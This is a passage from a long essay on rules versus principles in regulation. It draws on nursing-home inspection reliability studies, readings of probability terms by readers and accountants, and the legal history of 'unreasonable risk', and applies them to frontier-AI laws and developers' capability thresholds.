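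A standard that has hardened into a rule can also soften again. In 1927 Holmes turned a driver's duty of due care at a railway crossing into something close to a fixed rule: a driver who could not be sure whether a train was coming had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed to situations in which getting out would be unwise, and the Court retreated from the rule. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) uses the exchange to illustrate the usual view that rules are more predictable than standards, but a driver who had relied on Holmes's rule as settled law would have been mistaken.

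Black calls this problem in regulation the interpretive paradox, because a principle can be general on paper but precise in practice, as with AIM's unwritten 10% figure. The philosopher of law Meir Dan-Cohen used the term "acoustic separation" for a related gap, where the public hears one message from the law and officials apply another. When that happens, the regulator's staff read the principle consistently, but firms are no better informed.

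If Schauer is right, the contrast between shared reading and precise wording depends partly on how much time has passed. After twenty cases, the reading people share may be a detailed rule that nobody has published. That rule would give insiders certainty whether or not it was published, but publishing it would also help newcomers.

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) also calls the certainty and predictability arguments for rules "frequently overstated" and concentrates instead on how rules allocate power. A legislature makes the decision itself when it writes a number into a statute, but leaves much of it to whoever applies the statute when it writes a word like "adequate". Developers might therefore find a rule and a standard equally predictable and still care a great deal which one applies to them.

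### Principles that work without agreement

Shiffrin thinks the uncertainty of standards is often a virtue rather than a failure. A standard such as "take due care" forces people to ask themselves what they owe to others, whereas they may apply a clear rule by rote. Shiffrin thinks this deliberation is good for citizens and for democracy.

Shiffrin's main example is the Shared Space traffic movement, founded by the Dutch engineer Hans Monderman, which holds that drivers stop paying attention when signs and signals tell them what to do. Designers in some European villages removed road markings, signs and humps, and traffic speeds and accident severity fell. Experiments in busier places, including London, had similar results. The official inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant similarly found that regulation had turned operators into "rule-following automatons",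 as Decker records, and that their training paid too little attention to the principles of reactor safety.

Shiffrin does not claim that standards are always better, and accepts that suddenly removing rules from people who depend on them could work badly. The argument also depends on people knowing the standard and trying to follow it. Drivers in a village can also see at once whether a pedestrian has stopped. A developer may not learn for months that a safeguard has failed, and in the meantime it faces competitive pressure to release the model. An unclear duty might make its staff think harder, but they would have less feedback to correct them if they reasoned badly.

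Regulators can also enforce a principle before there is any agreement about what it means. In the 1990s one of the FSA's predecessors relied on broad duties to know the customer and give suitable advice when it made firms review pensions they had missold for years. Firms complained that this was retrospective, because the regulator had not objected at the time. The regulator went ahead anyway, with some political support. As with Citigroup, the regulator could act on a principle that had given firms poor warning.

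In *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, Lawrence Cunningham (2007) makes a different objection, that individual provisions can be more like rules or more like principles, but whole systems can't, because their provisions affect one another. For example, company directors' duties to shareholders sound like principles, but they operate alongside statutes, and courts have applied them so often that they now have much of the structure of rules. He suspects that governments call their systems "principles-based" largely to compete with other jurisdictions.

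Accounting supports Cunningham's point about labels. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, many people blamed America's "rules-based" accounting and praised Britain's "principles-based" alternative. Black reports that the legal scholar David Kershaw compared the relevant provisions and found them almost identical. If that is right, much of the difference between the two countries lay in how people applied the provisions, which would fit the view that certainty depends on shared reading.

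Cunningham's objection limits what we can conclude from a principle's lack of shared meaning. Even if nobody agreed on what "adequacy of mitigations" means, SB 53's reporting deadlines and its duty to publish a framework would still work. The phrase would fail to guide developers on one important decision, but the attorney general might still be able to enforce it.

### Four versions of the claim

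The claim that principles depend on shared reading can mean that shared reading is necessary, sufficient, or helpful, or that the regime itself produces it. Support for these four claims differs considerably.

The claim that principles-based regulation requires shared interpretation is too broad. The Citigroup penalty and the pensions review show that a regulator can enforce a principle even when firms had not agreed on how it applies, and Shiffrin shows that people can act on such a principle. The claim is much more plausible if it is limited to guidance in difficult cases. A developer can't know in advance whether borderline safeguards are adequate unless it has some idea how the enforcer will judge them, and it can't get that from a vague phrase.

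Shared reading is not sufficient either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the FSA and the banks seem to have understood each other well. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chair that year, told a parliamentary committee that supervisors had trusted markets to correct themselves. Supervisors checked that a bank had the right procedures and left the important decisions to its managers. Banks could predict what supervisors would ask of them, but the supervision still failed to protect the public.

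A shared understanding can also end abruptly. Senior staff at British banks had to pass a "fit and proper" test, which in practice had mostly meant a check for criminal convictions. After the financial crisis, the FSA began to interview candidates about their competence. According to Black, it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people between October 2008 and January 2010. The wording of the test had not changed, but anyone relying on the old reading was out of date.

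The evidence best supports the modest claim that shared reading helps. It makes prediction easier, reduces interpretive risk and lets a regulator leave more to firms. But this claim leaves open how much agreement is enough, and whether a published rule or a more forgiving enforcement policy would achieve the same results at less expense.

In the remaining version, the regime itself produces the shared reading through guidance, enforcement and daily contact between firms and officials. This describes AIM and the FSA's campaign on fairness reasonably well, but it becomes circular when combined with the claim that a shared reading is necessary. If a principle can't work until people share a reading of it, and they come to share one only by working with the principle, the regime can never start. Black finds the same circularity in trust, which principles-based regulation helps to create but needs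 from the start.

The circle is less troubling if agreement comes in degrees. People may at first agree only on easy cases, such as a developer that releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. That is enough for them to start arguing about harder cases, and a regulator can use detailed rules or lenient penalties in the meantime.

The evidence can also be circular. An observer who sees firms complying quietly may conclude that they share the regulator's reading, then cite their compliance as proof that shared reading works. Hindsight adds to the problem. After the Citigroup penalty, any bank could say that everyone had always known a dealer must consider the effect of a huge order. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would need to have people judge the same cases separately, before they knew what the regulator had decided.

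## How far people agree when they apply broad terms

Researchers have seldom tested regulators in this way. Agencies fear that a defence lawyer could use evidence that inspectors disagree, and a second inspection is expensive and disrupts the business. In the best-known exception, *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that Australian nursing home inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed with each other far more often than American inspectors applying hundreds of precise rules.

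The result surprised John and Valerie Braithwaite. Australia had adopted the standards in 1987, after a series of scandals. Officials, owners, unions and consumer groups had all helped negotiate them. One standard required a "homelike environment", and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements". The Braithwaites agreed at the time, and felt rather embarrassed when they described the standards to American regulators.

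The study mainly measures reliability, the extent to which different people judging the same case reach the same result. Validity is the extent to which that result is correct. A ruler labeled 12 inches that is actually 13 inches long gives the same wrong measurement every time, so it is reliable but not valid.

### Fifty nursing homes

The researchers chose 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, using quotas for size, ownership, state and the make-up of the inspection team. An official team of two or three inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. An experienced nurse inspected the home alone at the same time, and under the study's rules she could not discuss the standards with the team. The team and the nurse separately rated the home on each standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

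The researchers compared the two sets of ratings three times. The first comparison used the blind ratings, which each side had settled without knowing the other's. The two sides then met, explained their reasons and could change their minds. Finally, the team told the home's managers what it had found and passed the managers' response on to the nurse, after which both sides could revise their ratings again.

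The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores was 0.93 on the blind ratings (1 would be perfect). It rose to 0.96 after the two sides conferred and stayed there after the managers responded. The team and the nurse gave the same rating on "homelike environment" in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% afterwards. The figures for single standards better show whether people read a phrase the same way, because two raters can reach the same total while failing a home on different standards.

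### Agreement by chance

High agreement can mean very little if nearly every home passes. If two raters each passed 90% of homes at random, both would say "pass" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and "fail" in another 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time.

The kappa statistic corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most that the raters could have achieved above that level:

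kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters in the example agree on 90% of homes, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If half the homes pass, chance agreement falls to 50%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

*Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* compared the judgments of research nurses with those of the homes' own nurses. They agreed about urinary infections 89.1% of the time and about incontinence 91.4% of the time. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.45 for infections, against 0.78 for incontinence. About 8% of residents had an infection, so two nurses who usually recorded "no infection" would agree on most residents even without examining them carefully.

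The Australian ratings still show high agreement after correcting for chance. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.89 for "homelike environment" and 0.83 to 0.87 for a standard requiring homes to use restraints "correctly and appropriately". If 0.77 is the kappa for the blind ratings, raters would have agreed by chance on "homelike environment" in about 48% of homes, compared with the 88% in which they actually agreed.

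Easy passes don't explain the raters' agreement either. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the ratings were "met". The sample also leaned towards troubled homes, which met 18 standards on average, compared with 23 for homes generally. The raters agreed about failures as often as about passes. Studies of agreement among people grading AI developers' safety frameworks need the same checks, especially if most frameworks get similar grades.

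### Why hundreds of precise rules did worse

Braithwaite and Braithwaite set their results beside three American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

| Place | Homes | Time between inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | None | Same rating on "homelike environment" in 88% of homes |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
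| Tennessee | 21 | One day | Second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of the deficiencies |

The percentages are not directly comparable. The American ones count only the problems that a team cited, so they leave out every rule that both teams thought the home had followed. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites 20, but only five citations match. By the Tennessee measure, they agree 25% of the time. Counting every rule, they agree on 470 out of 500, or 94%, which sounds better than the Australian figure. But chance alone would give about 92%, so kappa is only 0.22. The Australian inspectors would therefore probably still show much higher agreement if both studies used the same measure.

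Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The American study with the best result sent both teams into the home at the same time, as the Australian study did. A home can change between two visits, but it will usually have fixed some of its problems, so the later team would be expected to find fewer. In both Tennessee and Wisconsin, the later team found more. The Braithwaites accept that all the samples were small and that their claim about American inspectors "may simply not be true". They would be surprised if it were wrong, because they also watched 103 inspections in the two countries and saw how the American teams worked.

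By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards for nursing homes, and with state rules added, most inspectors had over a thousand to check, more than they could keep in mind. One inspector said that the team used about 10% of the state regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others. The problems a team found depended on its members, with pharmacists finding pharmacy problems and nurses finding nursing problems. One team marked every dietary rule as met because the dietary problems looked too serious to check in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of the same rules.

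American inspectors usually decided what was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite, with one asking, "What will we call it?" The same bad practice could lead to one citation, several or none, depending on how hard they searched. The team leader then ticked "met" for the remaining rules without reading them. Having more rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion, although the people who wrote the rules had wanted them to have less.

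The Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss every one. They listed the good and bad evidence under each, and had to collect more if they didn't have enough. They also had to explain every rating to the home's managers, whereas American teams explained only the failures.

The Australian process also had inspectors rely on the residents' opinions. Two inspectors may never agree about what makes food nice, but they can usually agree about whether the residents like it. An American rule might instead set the temperature at which food leaves the kitchen, which is easier to measure but is a poorer guide to the quality of the meal.

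Detailed instructions on how to gather evidence also caused problems. In a New York trial, inspectors were supposed to judge whether a pressure sore was healing by reading the patient's chart. One inspector watched staff treating the sore and found that the care was inadequate. The evaluators recorded this as a departure from the instructions and therefore a cause of unreliability.

A precise term can still be clearer than a vague one. Two inspectors with a thermometer will agree about the temperature of soup. The trouble came from the size of the whole rulebook, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that "the pursuit of the reliability of parts causes the unreliability of the whole." SB 53 has too few deadlines and thresholds to overwhelm anyone, but the same problem could arise if regulators answered every dispute over "adequacy" by adding another rule.

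### Where the Australian agreement stopped

The study measured agreement only within each state. Two inspectors trained in Victoria might agree with each other but not with two trained in New South Wales, and the Braithwaites' fieldwork inclined them to think differences between states were a serious problem. Only two people made the independent ratings, and both were more experienced than the average inspector. *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991), the longer report behind the article, found strong support for reliability in general but raised doubts about some of the standards.

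Half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the other half because they interpreted the standards differently. Clearer wording could help only with the second half. If one rater talks to a resident whom the other never meets, they can interpret "dignity" the same way and still rate the home differently.

The inspectors may also have agreed partly because they all made the same limited checks. One standard said that residents should keep control of their money. To check this, inspectors asked staff how the system worked, looked at some documents and talked to residents and visitors. Any two inspectors who did this would probably give the same rating, but a full audit might have found that the home was stealing from its residents. American inspectors, who watched staff hand out medicines, often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors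 reliably missed such errors. Evaluators of an AI model who all ran the same tests could likewise agree about the model and all miss a danger that the tests didn't cover.

### What readers make of "very likely"

The evidence on words for probability is much less encouraging. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its terms official meanings. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

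Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the IPCC had in mind and gave the lowest and highest figures it might have meant. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely".

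Some of the confusion may have come from four sentences that the researchers had changed so that the negative terms appeared often enough. The changes produced awkward double negatives, such as the claim that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent. These double negatives can't explain the results for "very likely", which appeared in ordinary sentences.

Giving volunteers access to the IPCC's table of official meanings made little difference. Only 6% of those who could consult it gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official one, compared with 3% of those who had no table. Printing the numbers beside the words worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

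The pattern extends beyond Illinois and beyond English. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that people everywhere read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the study, say that 27% of participants understood the IPCC's meaning from the words alone and 40% did when they also saw numbers.

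In some ways, these readers had a harder task than the nursing-home inspectors. They worked alone, had no training in the terms, and never learned whether their answers were right. They also chose from a scale of 0 to 100, while the inspectors had only three categories. Two readers who answered 75% and 95% might both have chosen "high" if the options had been low, medium and high.

### "Probable" and "remote" in company accounts

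Accountants are a better comparison, because they have professional training and use these words at work. Under international standards, a company facing a lawsuit generally has to record a liability if it will "probably" have to pay. If payment is only possible, the company mentions the lawsuit in a note, and if the chance is "remote", it can leave the lawsuit out.

Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked American accountants and German-speaking auditors to assign probabilities to terms such as "remote". Of the German speakers, 62 judged the English words and 109 judged the official German translations. The Americans and the German speakers who judged the English words differed significantly in their average readings of nine of the 16 terms. The Americans gave "remote" the lowest probability of any term, and the German speakers gave it a higher one than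 the Americans did.

Translation added further differences, because the German phrases suggested more extreme probabilities at both ends of the scale than the English ones they translated. Auditors from Germany, Austria and Switzerland read the German phrases in much the same way, though only eight of them were Austrian. Doupnik and Richter also found no significant difference in how auditors familiar with international standards and those unfamiliar with them read the German phrases.

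Korean and Australian standard-setters found similar problems after both countries adopted the international standards. AASB and KASB's *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015) drew on 197 Australian and 464 Korean responses to questions about 14 terms. Accountants in the two countries interpreted some of the terms differently, and the official Korean translation used a single phrase for both "probable" and "likely". Accountants also interpreted "probably" more cautiously for a liability than for an asset. The final report reached consistent conclusions the following year, according to IAS Plus' *KASB and AASB publish final study on the influence of cultural background* (2016).

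People who assign different numbers to a probability term may still make the same decision. *Cross-cultural Differences in Interpreting IAS 37 Probability Phrases* (Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) found that American and Russian accounting students gave the terms different numerical values but were quite consistent in deciding whether to record or disclose a liability. In another experiment, *Do GAAP And IFRS Differ In Collectiblity Judgments Related To Revenue Recognition?*, Du, Alford and Smith gave people who prepare accounts either the American or the international definition of "probable". The definition made no difference to their judgments about whether customers would pay in five short scenarios.

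Suppose one accountant takes "probable" to mean at least 60% and another takes it to mean at least 75%. Both will record a lawsuit the company has a 90% chance of losing, and neither will record one with a 30% chance. They will disagree only about lawsuits between 60% and 75%. How often two people agree therefore depends on both the width of the gap between their thresholds and how many cases fall inside it. A study of easy cases will make any standard look well understood, but a firm deciding whether it needs a lawyer is probably worried about a case inside the gap.

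### What went with agreement

Four conditions were present where people agreed most: frequent contact, common training, cases that both sides could see, and discussion after each side had judged separately. No study changed one of these while holding the others constant, and the Australian inspectors had all four as well as a short list of standards. So it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

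The evidence on how contact affects agreement is mostly indirect. Inspectors in the same Australian state agreed closely. The Braithwaites suspected that inspectors in different states did not, even though all used the same 31 standards. California, New York and Illinois are about to apply nearly identical wording through separate offices, and could well run into the same problem.

Soon after official inspections, Braithwaite and Braithwaite asked 410 directors of nursing to rate the homes they ran. On average, their ratings matched the inspectors' on 92% of the standards. The directors gave themselves somewhat higher marks than the inspectors did, and some may already have known what the inspectors thought. But training probably helped them agree, since 93% of Australia's directors had taken a course on the standards. Training could also explain why the German-speaking auditors agreed across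 three countries, though they shared a language as well as a profession. Familiarity with a text alone seems to help much less, judging by the same auditors and by the readers who had the IPCC's table.

The nursing-home inspectors could also walk through the building, watch the staff and ask residents for their views. When they disagreed about "homelike", they could argue about a particular room. The IPCC's readers had only a sentence about the climate. Judging an AI developer's safeguards probably falls between these two cases, because two evaluators can try to break the same filter, but they can't observe a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

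Discussion is the only one of the four for which anyone measured agreement before and after. It improved agreement modestly, partly because agreement was already high. Some of the improvement came from sharing facts, since the independent nurse often realised she had missed something the team had seen. Each side gave its rating before the discussion, so the researchers could tell how much the two had agreed before either could persuade the other. If a developer and a regulator discuss a model before either has written down a view, their agreement may show only that one of them gave way.

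## What "unreasonable risk" can mean

The phrase "unreasonable risk" has no definite meaning for an AI model until someone settles which harms count, how likely they must be, what to compare the risk with, whether benefits can justify it, and who decides. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether its risk is unreasonable because they settled one of these questions differently.

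American chemicals regulators and carmakers have worked with the phrase "unreasonable risk" for about half a century. New York's legislature put it into an AI bill in June 2025 and had removed it by March 2026.

### The choices inside the phrase

Lawmakers find it easiest to specify the harms. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that passed that June, covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people. The amended text from the New York State Legislature uses California's test of more than 50 people in a single incident, so it would not cover the poisoning of sixty people one at a time over a year. It also does not count falls in share value.

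*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that even "risk" has more than one standard meaning. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that follows ISO 31000 could list losing customers to a rival as a risk alongside a biological attack, but under Guide 51 only the attack would count.

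Statutes seldom give a number for likelihood, but 2001 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, does. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if a single industrial activity has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing it in a year. The California and New York AI laws set their thresholds at almost the same number of victims but specify no probability. Some regulators also become stricter as the possible accident gets larger. Under Dutch guidance for sites that handle hazardous materials, an accident that kills ten times as many people is tolerable only if it is a hundred times rarer, although ten times rarer would be enough to keep expected deaths the same.

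Whether a risk is unreasonable depends as much on the alternative as on the probability of harm. A surgeon may accept a 1% chance of killing a patient who would probably die without the operation, but nobody would accept that chance for a haircut.

American negligence law lets courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues recall a 1932 case in which a court faulted the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Other tugs commonly went without one too, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later reduced the reasoning to a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

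B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

Hand also refused to let the towing industry's own habits set the standard. By the same reasoning, a practice would not become reasonable merely because all AI developers adopted it. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, may still carry weight in a negligence case.

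### Asbestos and the cost of a life

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a chemical already on the market only if it posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The act did not define the phrase, though it told the agency to consider both health effects and economic consequences. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) describes how the EPA made asbestos its test case because scientists had agreed since the 1960s that it caused cancer. The agency announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, and ten years later it banned almost all uses of asbestos.

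Manufacturers sued and won in the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected to how the EPA had judged the risk. The agency had compared a ban only with no regulation, when it should also have considered how many lives a milder rule would save and at what cost. It had also left many health benefits out of its calculations and then relied on them anyway. The court held that such benefits could tip a close case but could not be a "trump card" that justified any cost. For three of the banned products, the judges calculated that the ban would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over thirteen years, which they did not believe Congress would have considered reasonable.

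The EPA never reissued the rule, and it did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the act until Congress amended the act in 2016. The amendment kept the words "unreasonable risk" without defining them, but it barred the agency from considering "costs or other nonrisk factors" when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The EPA now considers costs only afterwards, when it chooses how to control the chemical. The same two words therefore required the EPA to weigh harm against cost in 1991 and to judge harm alone after 2016.

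Rothschild thinks Congress fixed the wrong problem. The agency's archives show that officials ignored risks to the general population, left out known illnesses and assumed that protective equipment would shield workers, against the advice of many EPA experts. They also refused to put a monetary value on the deaths they did count. Rothschild argues that the ban would have passed the court's test if they had counted everything. On this account, the choice of which harms to count did more damage than the rule about costs, and the 2016 amendment left that choice with the agency.

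That choice is still disputed. In 2024 the EPA decided to make one judgment for each chemical as a whole. In September 2025 it proposed returning to a separate judgment for each use and assuming, in most circumstances, that workers wear the required protection, according to Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026*. Under that proposal, a solvent could pose an unreasonable risk in paint stripper but not inside a sealed factory process. Business groups had already told the Fifth Circuit that the agency was in effect demanding that all risk be removed, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *East Fork Enterprises Inc v. EPA* (2024) records. After almost fifty years, the parties still disagree about what the phrase means. The interpretation also determines who may regulate a chemical, because Democrats won the 2016 amendment by agreeing that a federal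 finding of no unreasonable risk would override state restrictions.

### Engine fires and careful drivers

American vehicle law reached a stable interpretation sooner. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in them, and manufacturers must recall cars with safety defects. In 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington decided a case about some 1960s General Motors cars whose carburetors could leak fuel and cause engine fires. GM argued that few people were likely to be hurt. The court ruled that a defect is a safety matter, even if few injuries are expected, when it can cause something as dangerous as a sudden engine fire and nobody disputes that some fires will happen.

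That ruling came eleven years after the act. It is nearly the opposite of the asbestos decision, because the Washington judges did not ask what each life saved would cost. The statutes explain part of the difference, since the chemicals act required the EPA to consider economic consequences. But a reader who knew only the words "unreasonable risk" could not have predicted either result.

Engineers later built the phrase into their own standards. ISO 26262, published in 2011 for the electronics in cars, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. It defines a risk as unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a given context according to "valid societal moral concepts", which is nearly circular. The grading system is what makes the standard useful. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe an injury could be, how often drivers meet the situation, and how easily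 a driver could keep control. Steering that fails at motorway speed gets the top rating on all three and therefore the strictest grade, D. If any one rating falls by a step, so does the grade. Each grade requires particular design and testing methods.

The committee agreed on a procedure but never calculated how many deaths a grade D process would leave. Carmakers treat the risk that remains after they follow the procedure as reasonable. They can check whether they followed it, but two engineers can still rate the same hazard differently. In 2015 SAE International, an engineers' association, published guidance on how to rate hazards.

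Automated driving needed a different answer, because a car can cause a crash even when nothing in it malfunctions. A United Nations regulation adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than the risk from a car driven by a competent and careful person. For some manoeuvres, the regulation specifies this driver's reaction times. When another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking hard. Engineers can test a system against those numbers, but there is no obvious equivalent of the careful driver for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

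### What New York removed

The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 did contain the reported ban. It provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also required developers to have "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk and to test whether a model posed one. The bill defined critical harm in detail but did not specify what made a risk of it unreasonable. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that this gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion.

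The amended law removes the ban by repealing and replacing the whole article that contained it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, confirms this. The new article bars a large developer from deploying a model in New York only if the company has failed to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts or to pay its share of the regulator's costs.

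The ban may have been in force for about a week. Governor Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, on March 19. She signed the amendment on March 27.

City & State (2025) reported that Hochul had opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), she promised that developers would publish frameworks "with standardized criteria". The final act standardises the subjects a framework must cover, but each developer still chooses its own criteria for how much risk is too much.

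Courts could have worked out what "unreasonable risk" means for AI, as they did for asbestos and carburetors, though perhaps only after a decade. Without the ban, New York judges will have no reason to do so under this act. A federal duty of care, which Senate negotiators were considering in September 2026, would raise much the same question again.

### "Material" in California, "acceptable" in Europe

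California's SB 53 and the amended New York law use "foreseeable and material risk" in their shared definition of catastrophic risk. The phrase identifies the dangers a developer's framework must address, and neither law forbids a developer to release a model that poses one. It therefore has a different function from "unreasonable risk", though it looks like a milder form of it.

"Material" also refers to the size of a risk, while "unreasonable" refers to whether the risk is justified. A model that greatly speeds up vaccine research might create a material risk that is well worth taking. A tiny risk could be unreasonable under Hand's formula if the developer could remove it at almost no cost. SB 53 leaves benefits out of the definition.

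In American securities law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A judge might adapt that test and ask what would matter to a reasonable member of the public, or might take "material" to mean only "not trivial". A 1 in 10,000 chance of fifty deaths could be material under only one of these tests.

The definition settles part of the question of comparison. It excludes risk from information that anyone can already find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). So a developer can point to a textbook or website that contains the same dangerous facts, but not to a rival's chatbot. But the exclusion covers only information. A model that finds the mistake in someone's failed laboratory procedure does something no textbook does, and lawyers could argue at length about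 whether its advice was "substantially similar" to published material.

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to the ban that New York dropped, because a signatory may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable". The signatory writes its own test for this, but it must define measurable tiers of risk, describe them at least partly in terms of what models can do, include at least one tier that its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. The AI Office can then question the result.

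"Acceptable" does not specify who has to accept the risk. A developer's board, its customers and the people who might die in an attack could all judge the same risk differently. Timing also matters, because a developer that waits for the test results before writing its criteria can always find some that the model meets. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard sequence, in which an organisation decides during planning how much risk it will accept, before it analyses any particular danger.

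### Ability in place of risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The frameworks that followed generally state capability thresholds rather than a probability of disaster. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, set its "High" threshold for biology at a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

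Developers have a practical reason for this. The chance that a model contributes to an attack depends roughly on how many people want to carry one out, how many of them can access the model, how much it improves their chance of success, and how often its safeguards stop them. A company can measure how much the model helps by running a controlled trial in which one group of volunteers gets the model and another gets only the internet, but it cannot run a trial to measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

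Such a threshold works much like a grade in ISO 26262. It lets a company assign safeguards to a hazard without estimating deaths, and staff can apply it more consistently than "unreasonable risk". Carmakers can check whether a grade is strict enough against decades of crash records, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and experts disagree widely about the size of the underlying risk.

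A capability threshold can also be a poor substitute for estimating risk. Suppose two models give a would-be attacker the same help. One company offers its model only through a monitored service, and ten dangerous people misuse it in a year. Another lets anyone download its model, and a thousand do. Both models reach the same capability threshold, but the second creates about a hundred times the risk. Whether the safeguards beyond the threshold are good enough is therefore a separate judgment.

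Thresholds also impose a sharp cutoff on risk, which varies continuously. A model that falls just short of giving "meaningful" help may not be required to have special safeguards, although it is nearly as dangerous as one that just qualifies. The word "meaningful" brings back some of the vagueness that the threshold was meant to remove.

### More dangerous than what?

Most capability thresholds are implicitly comparative, because whether a model "helps" people depends on what they could do without it. The danger a model adds is called its marginal risk, and developers have measured it from different baselines.

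OpenAI's 2025 framework compared a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. That baseline is fixed, so a model's marginal risk does not shrink when other companies release dangerous models. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model would probably fall outside that category if a rival's model already enabled the same attack. OpenAI's framework did, however, allow the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and disclosed it publicly.

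There is a reasonable argument for comparing a model with its rivals. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model saves nobody and deprives its other users of something useful. A regulator who ignored this could force the most cautious company out of the market without hindering the attacker.

But the reasoning fails when everyone uses it. If two companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that stopping its own model would achieve nothing while the other remained on sale. Each therefore calls its marginal risk negligible, although stopping both would save lives. The same thing can happen over time. If ten models in turn each raise the yearly chance of an attack by 0.02 percentage points, none looks alarming compared with the one before it, but together they raise the chance by 0.2 percentage points.

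### One model, three verdicts

The figures about the AI model in this example are invented. Before AI could help attackers, the chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people was 1.0% a year. With a new model on sale, it is 1.2%. Without the new model it would still be 1.19%, because rival models already account for all but 0.01 percentage points of the increase.

| What the reader counts | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
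|---|---|---|
| The whole danger | 1.2% | 12 |
| The increase over a world without such models | 0.2 points | 2 |
| The increase over a world with the rival models | 0.01 points | 0.1 |

The developer could add a filter that costs $5 million a year and removes half of whatever danger the model adds. The model is worth $500 million a year to its users. A safety engineer, a lawyer in the attorney general's office and the developer's risk analyst all accept these figures.

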